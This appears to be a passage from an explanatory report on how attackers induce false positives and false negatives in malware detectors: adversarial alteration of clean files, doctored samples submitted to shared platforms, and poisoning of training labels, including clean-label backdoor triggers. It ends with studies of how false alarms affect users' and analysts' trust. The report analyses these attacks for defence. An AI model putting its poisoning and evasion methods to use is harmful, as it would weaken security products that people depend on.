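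The clean files all came from one fresh installation of Windows 10. Programs that ship with the same operating system tend to resemble each other, so an alteration that works on one may well work on many more. This might partly explain the two rates near 97%. Results on these files are also weak evidence about obscure business tools or packed commercial programs, whose scores often start closer to the threshold.

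The attacker also had an advantage in half of the pairs, because programs A, B, D and E used MalConv's internal calculations to choose their changes, which an outsider can't normally do with a commercial product. The experiment included no commercial products, so its results apply only to two well-known research models. The test by Salman and colleagues gives some independent support for the MalConv results. The rise in MalConv's false-positive rate in that test means that their attack succeeded on at least 80% of the clean files MalConv had previously passed.

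Results were much weaker three years earlier. *Generation of Adversarial Malware and Benign Examples Using Reinforcement Learning* (Kozák, Jureček and Lórencz, 2022) used an attacker that learned by trial and error from only the detector's verdict on each file.

| Target | Altered clean files flagged | Altered malware passed |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 3.45% | 68.64% |
| MalConv | 36.62% | 13.32% |
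| Most vulnerable of seven commercial products | 14.29% | 47.09% |

A different commercial product was the most vulnerable in each column. The other six flagged fewer than 0.5% of the altered clean files, and several flagged none. Kozák and colleagues concluded that causing false positives was far harder than evading detection, and attributed this to the care antivirus companies take to avoid false alarms. Their test was small, with about 320 clean files before they removed those that a detector already flagged.

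The later paper misreports this result by giving 14.29% as the figure for MalConv and describing the percentages as increases in the false-positive rate. The percentages are shares of altered files, so a detector's false-positive rate would rise by that much only if someone altered nearly every clean file it examined.

The two papers used the same kinds of detector, so the difference between their results probably comes mostly from the attack programs. Against the decision trees, the best success rate with clean files was 3.45% in the first paper and 84.1% in the second. The finding that false positives are harder to cause may therefore apply only to the first paper's attack. The figures for commercial products are harder to dismiss, because neither paper repeated that test with the stronger programs.

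### How a few altered files change the false-positive rate

Suppose attackers alter a share *r* of all the clean files that a detector examines, and *a* is the attack success rate among the files it would have passed. Then

FPR after the attack = FPR + (1 − FPR) × *r* × *a*.

The true-positive rate doesn't change if the threshold stays the same. A detector is usable only if its false-positive rate is close to zero, so even a very small *r* can multiply that rate.

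In the example with 1,000,000 files a day, 100 of them malicious, suppose an attacker changes 2,000 of the clean files, or one in 500. The mean score of these files rises from 0 to 3, and the standard deviation of their scores stays at 1. The other clean files don't change.

| Threshold | Altered files flagged | False alarms before | False alarms after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
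| 2.33 | 75% | about 9,900 | about 11,400 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 3.09 | 46% | about 1,000 | about 1,930 | 7.6% | about 4% |
| 3.72 | 24% | about 100 | about 570 | 38% | about 10% |

At the middle threshold, the detector flags about 930 of the 2,000 altered files. The false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.19%, and the detector still catches 82% of the malware.

A higher threshold makes this attack less likely to succeed, but the evasion attack in the earlier example succeeded most often at the highest threshold. An operator therefore can't pick a threshold that protects well against both. A higher threshold doesn't protect precision either. At a threshold of 3.72, the detector flags only a quarter of the altered files, but false alarms still rise nearly sixfold because there were so few before the attack.

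An operator who sees false alarms double may raise the threshold. Returning to 1,000 false alarms a day requires a threshold of about 3.41, which lowers the true-positive rate from about 82% to 72%. The detector then misses 28 malicious files a day instead of 18, even though the attacker has not changed any malware.

Raising the threshold mostly removes false alarms that have nothing to do with the attack. Ordinary false alarms fall from about 1,000 to 320, while those from altered files fall only from 930 to 680. The altered files score higher than nearly all other clean files, so the others drop below the threshold first.

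The change avoids about 95 false alarms for each extra miss. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, leaving the threshold at 3.09 would be slightly better. With that weighting, the best threshold rises only from 3.15 to about 3.23. It would be better to find out what the altered files have in common and handle them separately, but that requires someone to notice that they belong together.

These calculations assume an attacker can change 2,000 clean files a day on somebody else's network, 20 times the number of malicious files that arrive there. Few attackers could do this, but an attacker who wants to harm one software company needs only one file.

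### One program on many computers

One more false positive among the 999,900 clean files would raise the false-positive rate from 0.1000% to 0.1001%. No monitoring system would detect this change, and a test would reveal the error only if it included that file.

The damage depends on how many computers have the file and how much their users need it. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers with 2,000 clean program files on each, and the wrongly flagged file belongs to a program installed on 8,000 of them. If every installed copy is counted separately, the false alarm affects 8,000 of 20 million copies, or 0.04%. Yet four out of five employees lose the program, and if they need it to start work, the company may be unable to operate. The share of computers affected measures this harm better than either version of the false-positive rate.

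An attacker who triggers a false alarm on a widely installed program may do a lot of damage, but only for a short time, because vendors are likely to notice and fix the error quickly. False alarms on rare programs may last longer because few customers will complain.

### Doctored files and copied verdicts

In March 2013, many Microsoft customers complained that the company's antivirus program had quarantined printer software. Dennis Batchelder, Microsoft's director of anti-malware research, took about six hours to find the cause. Someone had added malicious code to a copy of a legitimate printer file. Microsoft had already classified the altered copy as malicious, and the genuine file looked so similar that the antivirus program quarantined it too. In the months that followed, Batchelder's team found thousands of clean files that someone had altered to look malicious.

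Batchelder's account appears in iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, a Reuters story from August 2015. The story reports an allegation, although its headline states it as fact. Two former employees of Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow antivirus company, said that for more than ten years the company had tricked rivals, including Microsoft, AVG and Avast, into flagging clean files, and that the attacks peaked between 2009 and 2013. According to the former employees, Kaspersky's engineers studied how competing products worked and anonymously submitted doctored versions of common programs to VirusTotal, which shares files with security companies. They said that Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against companies he thought were copying his work.

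Reuters did not name the two former employees, who declined to describe any particular attack in detail. Kaspersky Lab denied the accusations, calling them "meritless and simply false" in a statement quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Kaspersky denies faking anti-virus info to thwart rivals* (2015). It also said that it had been a victim itself in November 2012, when an unknown party caused it to misclassify files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. Reuters had no evidence connecting Kaspersky with the printer case.

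The evidence that such attacks happened is stronger than the evidence about who carried them out. AVG's former chief technology officer described waves of bad samples, usually four a year, over about four years ending in early 2013. Avast's employees found a large range of doctored network drivers, and its chief operating officer suspected skilled malware writers who wanted some fun at the industry's expense. Microsoft and Kaspersky also reported deliberate attempts to cause false alarms. All four companies had reason to blame an outsider rather than their own mistakes, but Batchelder's team at Microsoft had the altered files as evidence.

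Kaspersky openly acknowledged a different experiment, which it presented in January 2010 as proof that other companies copied its verdicts. iTnews reports that Kaspersky created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that it considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 security companies had declared all ten dangerous. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) reports instead that a German computer magazine created the files.

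Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, ran its own test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company had sent slightly modified clean files to testing laboratories and told them the files were clean. Seven products flagged the files at once, and half of the products did a week later, although Dr.Web never flagged them. The first seven products can't have copied a verdict from Dr.Web, so something about the modified files probably looked suspicious. The later ones may have followed the first seven or made the same mistake independently. Kaspersky's experiment is stronger evidence of copying because it began with a false verdict, but neither account mentions a comparison group of similar files without a false verdict.

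Sharov doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked other companies. He argued that a company which analyses every file itself would never be fooled in this way. Such analysis would stop a false verdict from spreading, but the printer case is harder because the doctored file did contain bad code, and a careful analyst would also have called it malicious. The mistake was applying that verdict to the genuine file, and preventing it requires a check against known clean software.

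### Which of these attacks work on learned detectors

Researchers had already shown in the laboratory that attackers could make automatically generated rules block legitimate traffic. Barreno and colleagues describe Chung and Mok's 2006 "allergy attack" on Autograph, a system that generates rules for blocking computer worms. Autograph looks for computers that behave as if they were infected and derives blocking rules from the traffic they send. The attacker makes a computer behave as if it were infected, then uses it to send traffic that resembles normal visits to a chosen service. Autograph generates rules that block this traffic, so real visitors can no longer reach the service.

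Autograph's rules are signatures, but its weakness comes from how it obtains them, so any detector that trains automatically on whatever a suspicious source sends could make a similar mistake. A detector is less exposed if its developers choose and check its training files, and not exposed at all if nobody retrains it. The allergy attack is causative in the taxonomy's terms.

The attack with the doctored printer file applies more directly to learned detectors, because they are supposed to recognize variants of known malware. If a training set contains many doctored copies of a clean program, all correctly labelled as malicious, the detector may learn that the features they share with the original are signs of malware. This is less likely if the training set also contains enough genuine copies labelled as clean, since the same features then appear in clean files too.

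Copied verdicts can end up in the labels used to train a detector. The 14 companies in Kaspersky's experiment would have been enough to label a file as malware under the voting rules of Joyce and colleagues and of Kan and colleagues, unless excluding related products left too few. A harmless file could then enter a training set labeled as malware. One wrong label among millions usually makes little difference, but it may matter more for an unusual program with few close relatives in the training data.

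All these routes change what the detector's makers believe or what the detector learns. Kozák and Jureček's experiments instead change a file and leave the detector unchanged. None of the incidents Reuters reported clearly involved that kind of attack on a learned model.

### Whether attackers can reach the files that people use

An attacker usually can't control the clean files on a victim's computer. People get their accounting program, for example, from its maker, so a detector that flags only a doctored copy somewhere else does them no harm. An attacker who can replace programs on the victim's computer has little reason to settle for a false alarm. Barreno and colleagues make a similar point about learned systems in general. They found few attacks that cause false positives without influencing training, and they suspect that such an attacker has easier ways to deny service.

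This is a good reason not to expect thousands of altered clean files a day. It also limits what a software company can learn from laboratory success rates. A rate of 97% means that the detector flags 97% of the altered copies, but the experiment does not measure whether it then also flags the originals.

Attackers who use shared samples don't need access to their victims' computers. In the printer case, Microsoft's own product applied the false verdict to the genuine file on customers' computers. The attack depended on the two files being similar and the verdict being broad enough to cover both. When companies copy each other's verdicts, an attack requires even less, because one company's mistake or deliberate false report can spread to products that have never properly examined the file.

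Some clean files also contain content from strangers. A mailbox stores messages from anyone who writes to it, and many programs log requests from outside. A scanner that examines the whole file may flag it because of the part an outsider supplied. This danger is more obvious for signature scanners than for learned detectors of malicious programs, which mostly score executable files. Installers and other packages that combine material from several suppliers are closer to what learned detectors examine. A monotone detector would be especially vulnerable, because added content can raise its score but never lower it.

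An attacker may also own the clean file. Kozák and colleagues suggest that a company that makes both antivirus and other software could alter its own software so that rival antivirus products flag it. The company would have full control over the file and could test it against those products before release. However, its own customers would be the first to see the false alarms and would be annoyed by them, so the plan makes sense only if they blame the rival.

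A related attack does not alter the legitimate party's files or traffic. Barreno and colleagues describe a hypothetical attacker who sends intrusions that appear to come from a legitimate computer, so that an intrusion prevention system blocks that computer. The system correctly detects an attack but misidentifies its source. They report no instance of this attack.

Vendors have made the known routes harder to use. AVG's waves of bad samples stopped after it set up special filters and improved its detection engine, according to its former technology chief, though the attackers may also have lost interest. Security executives told Reuters in 2015 that false positives had become much less of a problem, partly because companies no longer accepted each other's verdicts so readily. Sharov said a vendor can also test its product against a large collection of clean files before releasing an update,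 but he admitted that no company can collect every clean file. Such a test is most likely to protect common software, such as printer drivers, and may not protect a program with a few hundred users.

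## Poisoned training data and both error rates

The attacks described so far mostly alter files and leave the detector unchanged. A poisoning attack changes what the detector learns, so it can also cause errors on unaltered files. The attacker has to get files or labels into the training data, and the usual ways of collecting that data make this possible.

### How a stranger's file becomes training data

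A detector needs more labelled files than a company can easily gather and check itself. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) put the number at tens to hundreds of millions in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*. Clean software is particularly hard to cover because it includes custom programs and many versions of popular ones. Security companies therefore often rely on threat feeds, streams of files that users submit to a shared platform, with labels based on antivirus verdicts. They may also add a small set of files they have vetted themselves.

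Strangers can also get files into research collections that take their labels from VirusTotal. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* that anyone can submit a file there and that subscribers can obtain the files and reports. Clean files may come from a more closely watched source, such as the Google Play store for Android apps.

Developers have to retrain detectors because of concept drift, which leaves the detectors exposed to poisoning. A detector retrained on recent submissions may learn from whatever strangers have uploaded since the last round.

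An attacker who can submit files still doesn't choose their labels. Severi and colleagues get around this with a clean-label attack, which uses clean files that the engines correctly label as clean. Yang and colleagues instead alter files slightly, in ways that change the engines' verdicts but barely change the features a learned detector uses. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) do something similar with Android apps, but only to get clean apps labelled as malware.

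### Three aims and the rates they move

| Attacker's aim | Error rate that rises | Figures that can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Make the detector worse in general | Either or both, depending on the threshold | Whichever rate the operator holds fixed |
| Let malware with a hidden trigger pass | FNR, for malware that carries the trigger | All overall rates, F1 and AUC |
| Make a kind of clean software look malicious | FPR, mainly for that software | Overall FPR, F1 and AUC |

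A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a pattern that the detector has learned to treat as a sign of a clean file. The survey *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) distinguishes backdoors, which affect any file that contains the trigger, from targeted poisoning, which causes errors on particular files. Neither changes the model's behaviour on ordinary files, so testing on ordinary files won't reveal them.

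### How a new threshold turns one error into the other

Retraining changes the scores, so the old threshold may no longer give the old error rates. Researchers usually set a new threshold for each retrained model to give a fixed false-positive rate, then compare true-positive rates. This makes the comparison fair, but it hides whether the poisoning initially raised false positives or false negatives.

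Suppose poisoning raises the scores of all clean files by half a point in the invented detector with two bell curves.

| Effect of poisoning | Threshold | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.09 | 0.1% | 82% |
| Clean files score 0.5 higher | 3.09 | 0.48% | 82% |
| Clean files score 0.5 higher, threshold reset | 3.59 | 0.1% | 66% |
| Malware scores 0.5 lower | 3.09 | 0.1% | 66% |

The last two rows have the same error rates, although the poison affected clean files in one and malware in the other. In the example with 1,000,000 files a day, an operator who keeps the old threshold gets about 4,800 false alarms a day instead of 1,000. An operator who resets the threshold still gets 1,000 false alarms but misses 34 malicious files a day instead of 18.

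Lan and colleagues report both error rates for the same attack. They simulated it on a collection of about 40,000 Android apps, half of them malware, by labelling some of the clean training apps as malicious. The table shows the results for three detectors, all using Drebin's features, when the mislabelled apps made up 10% of the training set, or about a fifth of its clean apps.

| Detector | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | TPR at an FPR of 1% | FPR at a TPR of 95% |
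|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 60.1% → 39.7% | 92.4% → 74.6% | 1.7% → 6.0% |
| Decision trees | 85.2% → 76.8% | 96.5% → 94.1% | 0.6% → 1.4% |
| Neural network | 54.9% → 6.2% | 90.3% → 56.6% | 2.1% → 11.1% |

The poison trained the detectors to classify some clean apps as malicious, but its effect appears in the first two columns only as missed malware. It also harmed the neural network much more than the decision trees. With 1% of the training set poisoned, detection rates at an FPR of 0.1% fell by 1 to 12 percentage points. Those losses were smaller than the standard deviation across ten repeats, so they are less certain.

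Resetting the threshold works only if the operator has a reliable set of clean files. If those files come from the same feed, they will not include the clean programs that the attacker got labelled as malicious, so the operator will underestimate the false-positive rate and set the threshold too low.

### Altered clean files compared with altered malware

Kozák and Jureček claim in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* that altered clean files have a "more decisive influence" in poisoning than altered malware. They added the files from their evasion experiments to the training data of a decision-tree detector and tested the detector on 200,000 ordinary files, half of them malware. Their main comparison combined altered files from all the attack programs in a training set of 30,000.

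| FPR | TPR, altered clean files | TPR, altered malware | TPR, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83.88% | 86.07% | 86.43% |
| 2% | 89.42% | 90.58% | 90.92% |
| 3% | 91.80% | 92.79% | 92.77% |
| 4% | 92.96% | 93.92% | 93.81% |
| 5% | 93.41% | 94.81% | 94.67% |

These results are for a contamination rate of 10%. The paper defines this rate as a share of the whole training set, but a rate of 100% corresponds to 15,000 altered files, which is only half the set. The table may therefore describe only 1,500 altered files, or 5% of the set.

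Altered clean files did more harm at every false-positive rate, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. At an FPR of 1%, they led to about 2,200 more missed files out of 100,000. A gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance in such a large test set, but it could be partly due to chance in the choice of training files. The paper gives one figure for each setting and doesn't report how much results would vary across repeated training runs.

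The experiments with one attack program at a time suggest that such variation matters. Their training sets had only 2,000 files, and the detector was weak even before poisoning, with a TPR of 62.4% at an FPR of 1%. Altered malware did more harm in five of the eight pairs of attack program and target, and altered clean files did more in three. The average TPR after poisoning was 61.6% for both. Four of the 16 poisoned detectors did better than the unpoisoned one, by up to 1.4 percentage points. A larger training set should give steadier results, but a gap of one or two points needs repeated runs to be convincing.

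The two groups of files also differed in more than the direction of the attack. All the altered clean files came from one Windows installation, so adding them may have made the clean half of the training set less varied. Many of the alterations were designed to fool MalConv and may have had little effect on the features the decision trees use. Kozák and Jureček acknowledge that they tested only one type of model.

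The paper doesn't specify the labels of the altered files, so it is also unclear how the poisoning worked. If the altered clean files were labelled as malware, they could have raised the scores of other clean files. If they kept their correct label, the detector could have learned to treat malicious-looking content as harmless, which would lower the scores of malware. Either mechanism would reduce the TPR at a fixed FPR.

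The results therefore support only the claim that altered clean files did slightly more harm in one combined experiment. They don't show that this holds for other models or files. They also don't show how much harm the poisoning did overall, because the paper gives no figure for the larger training set without poisoning.

### A miss rate that rises while F1 stays still

Košťál and Jureček found a much larger effect with far less poisoned data. They trained decision-tree detectors on ordinary files plus some of the malware they had altered, and varied the amount of altered malware and the share of it labelled as clean. This simulates a vendor that takes its labels from another detector, which the altered malware may have fooled.

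Their evasion rate is the share of altered malware that the retrained detector labels benign, which is the false-negative rate for that malware. They also measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on ordinary test files. The table gives results for the collection sorted by family.

| Training data | Evasion rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No altered malware | 26.1% | 0.9960 |
| 0.5% altered malware, all labelled clean | 92.8% | 0.9960 |

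F1 didn't change because the test set contained none of the altered malware. Even when mislabelled malware made up 20% of the training data, F1 fell only to 0.9913. A developer who checked a new model against the usual test set would probably have approved it.

The effect in practice would depend on how common the altered malware was. Suppose it made up 10% of all malware, and the detector caught 99.2% of the rest, as it did before poisoning. The overall miss rate would rise from 3.3% to about 10%.

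Labelling the added malware correctly, which turns the same procedure into adversarial training, had the opposite effect. The evasion rate generally fell below its starting level of 26.1% when all the labels were correct, and also when a tenth were wrong. When a fifth or more were wrong, it rose well above that level at every amount of poison tested.

The rise in evasion rate from 26.1% to 92.8% probably overstates the effect on a better detector. Košťál and Jureček believe the detector had overfitted to a collection with only 17 families and many similar files. It caught 27.5% of the malware in the second collection, which was sorted by type. A detector trained on that second collection let through 72.9% of altered malware before any poisoning, so its evasion rate could not rise as much. Mislabelling still raised the rate, although this detector tolerated a somewhat larger share of wrong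 labels.

### Hidden triggers

The attack by Severi and colleagues poisons the training data without introducing wrong labels, which a careful check might find. The attacker adds a chosen combination of feature values to clean files and submits them, and antivirus engines correctly label them as clean. If enough of these files reach the training set, the detector learns to treat the combination as strong evidence that a file is clean. The attacker can then add the same combination to malware so that the detector misses it.

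The attacker wants the poisoned detector to give the same verdict as an unpoisoned one on every ordinary file. Its true-positive rate, false-positive rate, precision and F1 would then match the unpoisoned detector's in a normal test, even if it labeled every malicious file with the trigger benign. An evasion attack may have to alter each malicious file until the detector labels it benign, but one successful trigger can work for many files.

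Severi and colleagues tested the attack on Windows programs, PDF documents and Android apps, with several types of model. They report high success rates in several scenarios, including some in which the attacker knew little about the model or could change only features that would not break the program. They also found the poisoned samples hard to detect because clean software varies so much.

*Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) presents a trigger that works for a chosen set of malware rather than for malware in general, so someone who tested it on other malware might find nothing wrong. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) studies how the trigger's feature values affect the attack's success and its risk of detection.

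Kozák and Jureček describe an earlier attack of this kind that raised the false-negative rate for selected malware to over 80% with little effect on other files, but it required poisoning 15% of the training data.

### Clean programs as targets, and evidence from real sources

An attacker can make a detector flag one clean program by adding very few files to its training data. Lan and colleagues labelled five slightly different versions of TikTok as malware and added them to the training set, where they made up 0.015% of the files. At an FPR of 1%, the linear model and the decision trees flagged the genuine app in all ten repeats, and the neural network flagged it in eight. The overall malware detection rate changed by about one percentage point at most.

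A stricter threshold protected some detectors more than others. At an FPR of 0.1%, the linear model never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 poisoned versions, and the decision trees flagged it every time only with 500. But two detectors with other feature sets still flagged it in eight and nine of the ten repeats with only five versions. The experiment covered one app, and the researchers calculated the features of the poisoned versions instead of building the versions themselves.

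Yang and colleagues tried to make detectors pass 30 malicious programs and flag 30 clean ones, using labels from 13 antivirus engines. With 100 poisoned files for each target, eight kinds of detector passed an average of 96.7% of the target malware and flagged 87.5% of the target clean programs. The paper reports that the poison made up 0.06% of the training set, but that figure is for one target, and the poison for all 60 made up 3.7%. In a separate test with the ransomware WannaCry as the only target, 100 poisoned files made all eight detectors pass it.

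Average F1 fell by at most 0.15 percentage points in each of these experiments. It could hardly have fallen further, because 60 wrong verdicts in a test set of about 48,000 files would lower F1 by only about 0.12 points.

Both groups also tested whether they could change labels on VirusTotal. Lan and colleagues uploaded 160 altered clean apps, and an average of 13 out of 62 engines flagged each one, enough for a malware label under the voting rules described earlier. No engine flagged any of the 20,284 apps they had repackaged without the misleading content. Yang and colleagues raised the average number of detections for 30 clean programs from 0 to 25.9. Their changes to malware lowered its average from 52.4 to 29.4, still enough for a malware label. On current evidence, an attacker can get clean software mislabelled on VirusTotal more easily than malware.

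These checks show the labels are vulnerable, but neither group showed that a vendor had trained a product on such files. Yang and colleagues note that real training pipelines may filter out near-duplicates, rescan files later, or have people review them.

*Making Machine Learning Systems Robust for Security*, by the security company Trend Micro, describes a case from products in use. A type of malware infected a Windows system file that helps computers look up internet addresses. Some companies had trained their detectors on data that included infected copies, and the detectors' false-positive rates rose because the clean file looked so similar. Trend Micro gives no figures, and its account doesn't suggest that anyone infected the file to poison a detector.

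## How false alarms change what users and analysts do

Error rates describe what a detector flags, but in many products a person decides what to do next. A user can delete a flagged file or open it anyway, and an analyst can investigate an alarm or close it. A false-positive attack could therefore lead people to ignore alarms, which would help malware get through without changing how the detector scores it.

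### What ignored alarms cost

Let *h* be the share of real alarms that people heed. Then

malware stopped = TPR × *h*.

At its middle threshold, the invented detector has a TPR of 82%. Of the 100 malicious files in the daily example, it stops 74 if people heed 90% of its real alarms, but only 41 if they heed half. Testing the detector would not reveal this difference, because its own rates are the same in both cases.

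People can also switch the product off or add exclusions, which tell it to ignore certain files or activity. If a share *o* of malware arrives where the product is off or an exclusion applies, the product stops (1 − *o*) × TPR × *h* of all malware. With *h* at 90%, raising *o* from 0 to 10% lowers the share stopped from 74% to 66%.

A stricter threshold can stop more malware if it makes people take alarms seriously. At a threshold of 3.72, the invented detector catches only 61% of malware, but if people heed 90% of those alarms, it stops 55%, more than the 41% it stops at the middle threshold when people heed half of them.

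Because *h* counts only real alarms, it would be 100% for analysts who acted on every real alarm and dismissed every false one, even though they would heed just 7.6% of all alarms at the middle threshold. A fall in the share of all alarms heeded may simply mean that people recognize the false ones.

### The trust argument

The claim that a false-positive attack erodes trust, and so lets malware in, has four premises:

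1. The induced false alarms reach people who have to respond to them.
2. Those people notice that the alarms are false.
3. They then heed alarms less, add exclusions or switch protection off.
4. Real malware gets through as a result.

*Scaring and bullying people into security won't work* (2015) argues that frequent false positives make security measures less credible and teach users to disregard them, a common view in security research. Axelsson expected false alarms to have the same effect on staff who watch for intrusions.

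None of the studies described below measured trust after a deliberate false-positive attack. Their false alarms were accidental or part of an experiment, so the claim about how attacks affect trust is an inference. The inference is reasonable when people can't tell why an alarm was false. But an attack may produce a short burst of alarms about one program, and people who learn that someone caused it may blame the attacker instead of the product.

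### Acting on an alarm and feeling safe without one

Psychologists distinguish two ways of depending on a warning system, compliance and reliance. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance as the tendency to act on an alert, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting when there is none. Someone who deletes a file because the antivirus program flagged it is complying, and someone who opens an attachment because the program raised no alarm is relying on it.

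In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. Compliance makes sense if most alarms are real, and reliance makes sense if most unflagged files are clean. In the earlier example where an attacker altered 2,000 clean files a day, precision fell from 7.6% to about 4%, while the share of unflagged files that were clean stayed at about 99.998%. A rational user would therefore have less reason to comply with alarms but no less reason to rely on the detector when it raises none.

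An evasion attack can also give users less reason to comply with alarms. When attackers lowered every malware score by one point, real alarms fell from 82 to 46 a day while false alarms stayed at about 1,000, so precision fell to 4.4%. Users would be less likely to notice this, because false alarms interrupt them but they may never learn of a missed file.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested the theory in an experiment reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* and again in a journal in 2007. They paid 32 students to follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge. The students pressed a key if the gauge's value left a safe range, which counted as a system failure. One group had no help. The other three each had an automated aid that announced failures, and knew whether theirs was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Each student completed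 80 scored trials, half of them with a failure.

| | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures the aid announced | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| False alarms from the aid | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Failures that students reported | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Trials without a failure where students reported one | 7% | 30% | 18% |
| Average response time | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |

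(The third and fourth rows follow from how often students agreed with the aid.)

Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials, but students did worse with the one that raised false alarms. Students using that aid were slower and less accurate than those with no aid, who took 0.82 seconds on average to respond. False alarms also reduced reliance, which the theory did not predict. The false-alarm aid never missed a failure, so students could safely ignore the gauge while it was silent. But they followed the target less accurately then than students with the perfect aid did, which suggests they kept checking the gauge. Misses seemed to reduce only reliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people may conclude the aid is unreliable in general.

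The experiment only partly supports the trust argument. Students whose aid raised false alarms still acted on 93% of its real alarms (*h*) and 35% of its false ones, or about 67% of all alarms. The main effect was delay, because these students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect aid.

Responding to malware alarms differs from this task in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. More than half of the aid's alarms were real, a far higher share than in the daily example. Students could also check the gauge, which is how the group with the miss-prone aid found 96% of failures even though the aid flagged only 20%. Most computer users can't check a file themselves, so a miss usually leaves them unprotected. So although false alarms hurt performance more than misses did in this task, they aren't necessarily worse in an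 antivirus product. Each group also had only about eight students.

Results from other tasks are mixed. Zhao et al. (2019), in *Error Type, Risk, Performance, and Trust*, conclude from two earlier studies of drivers that misses seem to harm performance on a second task more than false alarms do. In a mine-detection task where people received advice from both a machine and another person, the machine's false-alarm rate did not affect how much they trusted the machine.

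Chen, Mishler and Hu (2021), in *Automation Error Type and Methods of Communicating Automation Reliability Affect Trust*, found that trust and performance in a security setting depended on both the type of error and how people learned about the system's reliability. This supports the claim that false positives and false negatives affect people differently, but an effect on trust in an experiment does not establish an effect on infections on real computers.

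### Whether people see the alarms and recognize them as false

Not every false verdict reaches a person. A product can send a suspicious file to a sandbox and clear it without telling anyone, and a vendor may correct a mistake before many customers run the file. But some induced alarms have reached users, as in Microsoft's 2013 printer case.

Most people find it hard to recognize a false alarm. A user who sees a warning about an unfamiliar download may delete the file and never learn that it was clean. The false alarm could even increase the user's trust in the product, because it appears to have prevented an infection. Trust is more likely to suffer when the alarm concerns a program the user already knows. Familiarity with a blocked website also strongly affects how people respond to a browser's malware warning.

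Experiments often give participants information that ordinary users lack. In Dixon and colleagues' study, the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether the answer was right. In *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018) distinguish between people who read how reliable a phishing detector is and people who find out by using it. *Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context* describes an experiment that varies both, with only some participants getting feedback on their choices. Home users usually get neither a reliability figure nor feedback, so they may learn about false alarms far more slowly.

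Professional analysts are better placed than users to judge alarms. They work in security operations centres (SOCs), teams that monitor an organization's computers and networks. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 analysts at one European centre on six cases based on real alarms there. The analysts correctly judged whether an alarm was true or false in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted which analysts explained the cases well.

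This supports the second premise for analysts, at least when they have time to look and know that researchers are watching. The poor explanations can also affect trust, because an analyst who correctly calls an alarm false but misunderstands the cause may distrust the wrong tool or write an exclusion that is too broad.

Analysts don't treat every unnecessary alarm as a mistake by the product. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21, from seven security operations centres. The title comes from an analyst who said that 99% of the alarms at his centre were false positives, "but we still have to look at them." Alahmadi and colleagues found that most of these false positives were "benign triggers", where a rule correctly matched activity with a legitimate business reason. One company set off an alarm for database attacks whenever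 it sold a "drop table", because the words are also a database command.

When a detector flags a clean file because it behaves like malware, the alarm is still a false positive, but an analyst who understands why the file was flagged may not lose trust in the product. If an attacker makes clean files look malicious, analysts might explain the resulting alarms in the same way.

### What people do after too many false alarms

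*Phishing for Billions*, SoS-VO's summary of research at the University of Arkansas, reports that people grow sceptical of programs that repeatedly flag harmless messages, and that too many false alerts lead them to disregard the tool. It also reports that regular alerts from a very accurate program increased trust.

The evidence from professionals is less clear. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of 20 practitioners agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. But *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found from interviews that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. The two findings are compatible if analysts dislike the extra work but can cope with it. The survey did not use a random sample, and only two respondents reported using tools based on machine learning.

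Some analysts also have reasons to take weak alarms too seriously. People who monitored systems for outside customers told Alahmadi and colleagues that analysts forwarded many alarms to be safe because they were afraid of missing something. Where an analyst's employer could lose a contract over a missed attack, false alarms may lead to more unnecessary work rather than more ignored alarms.

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) had two groups of people judge simulated alarms, of which 50% were false for one group and 86% for the other. They measured how many real attacks people recognized, how precise their judgments were and how long they took. Precision can be lower in the second group without any loss of trust or attention. If people in both groups recognized 90% of real alarms and wrongly accepted 20% of false ones,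 their precision would be 82% in the first group and 42% in the second. In an earlier paper, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, Roden, Layman and colleagues (2019) suggest, based partly on personal experience, that analysts get comfortable with high false-alarm rates because false alarms teach them what normal activity looks like.

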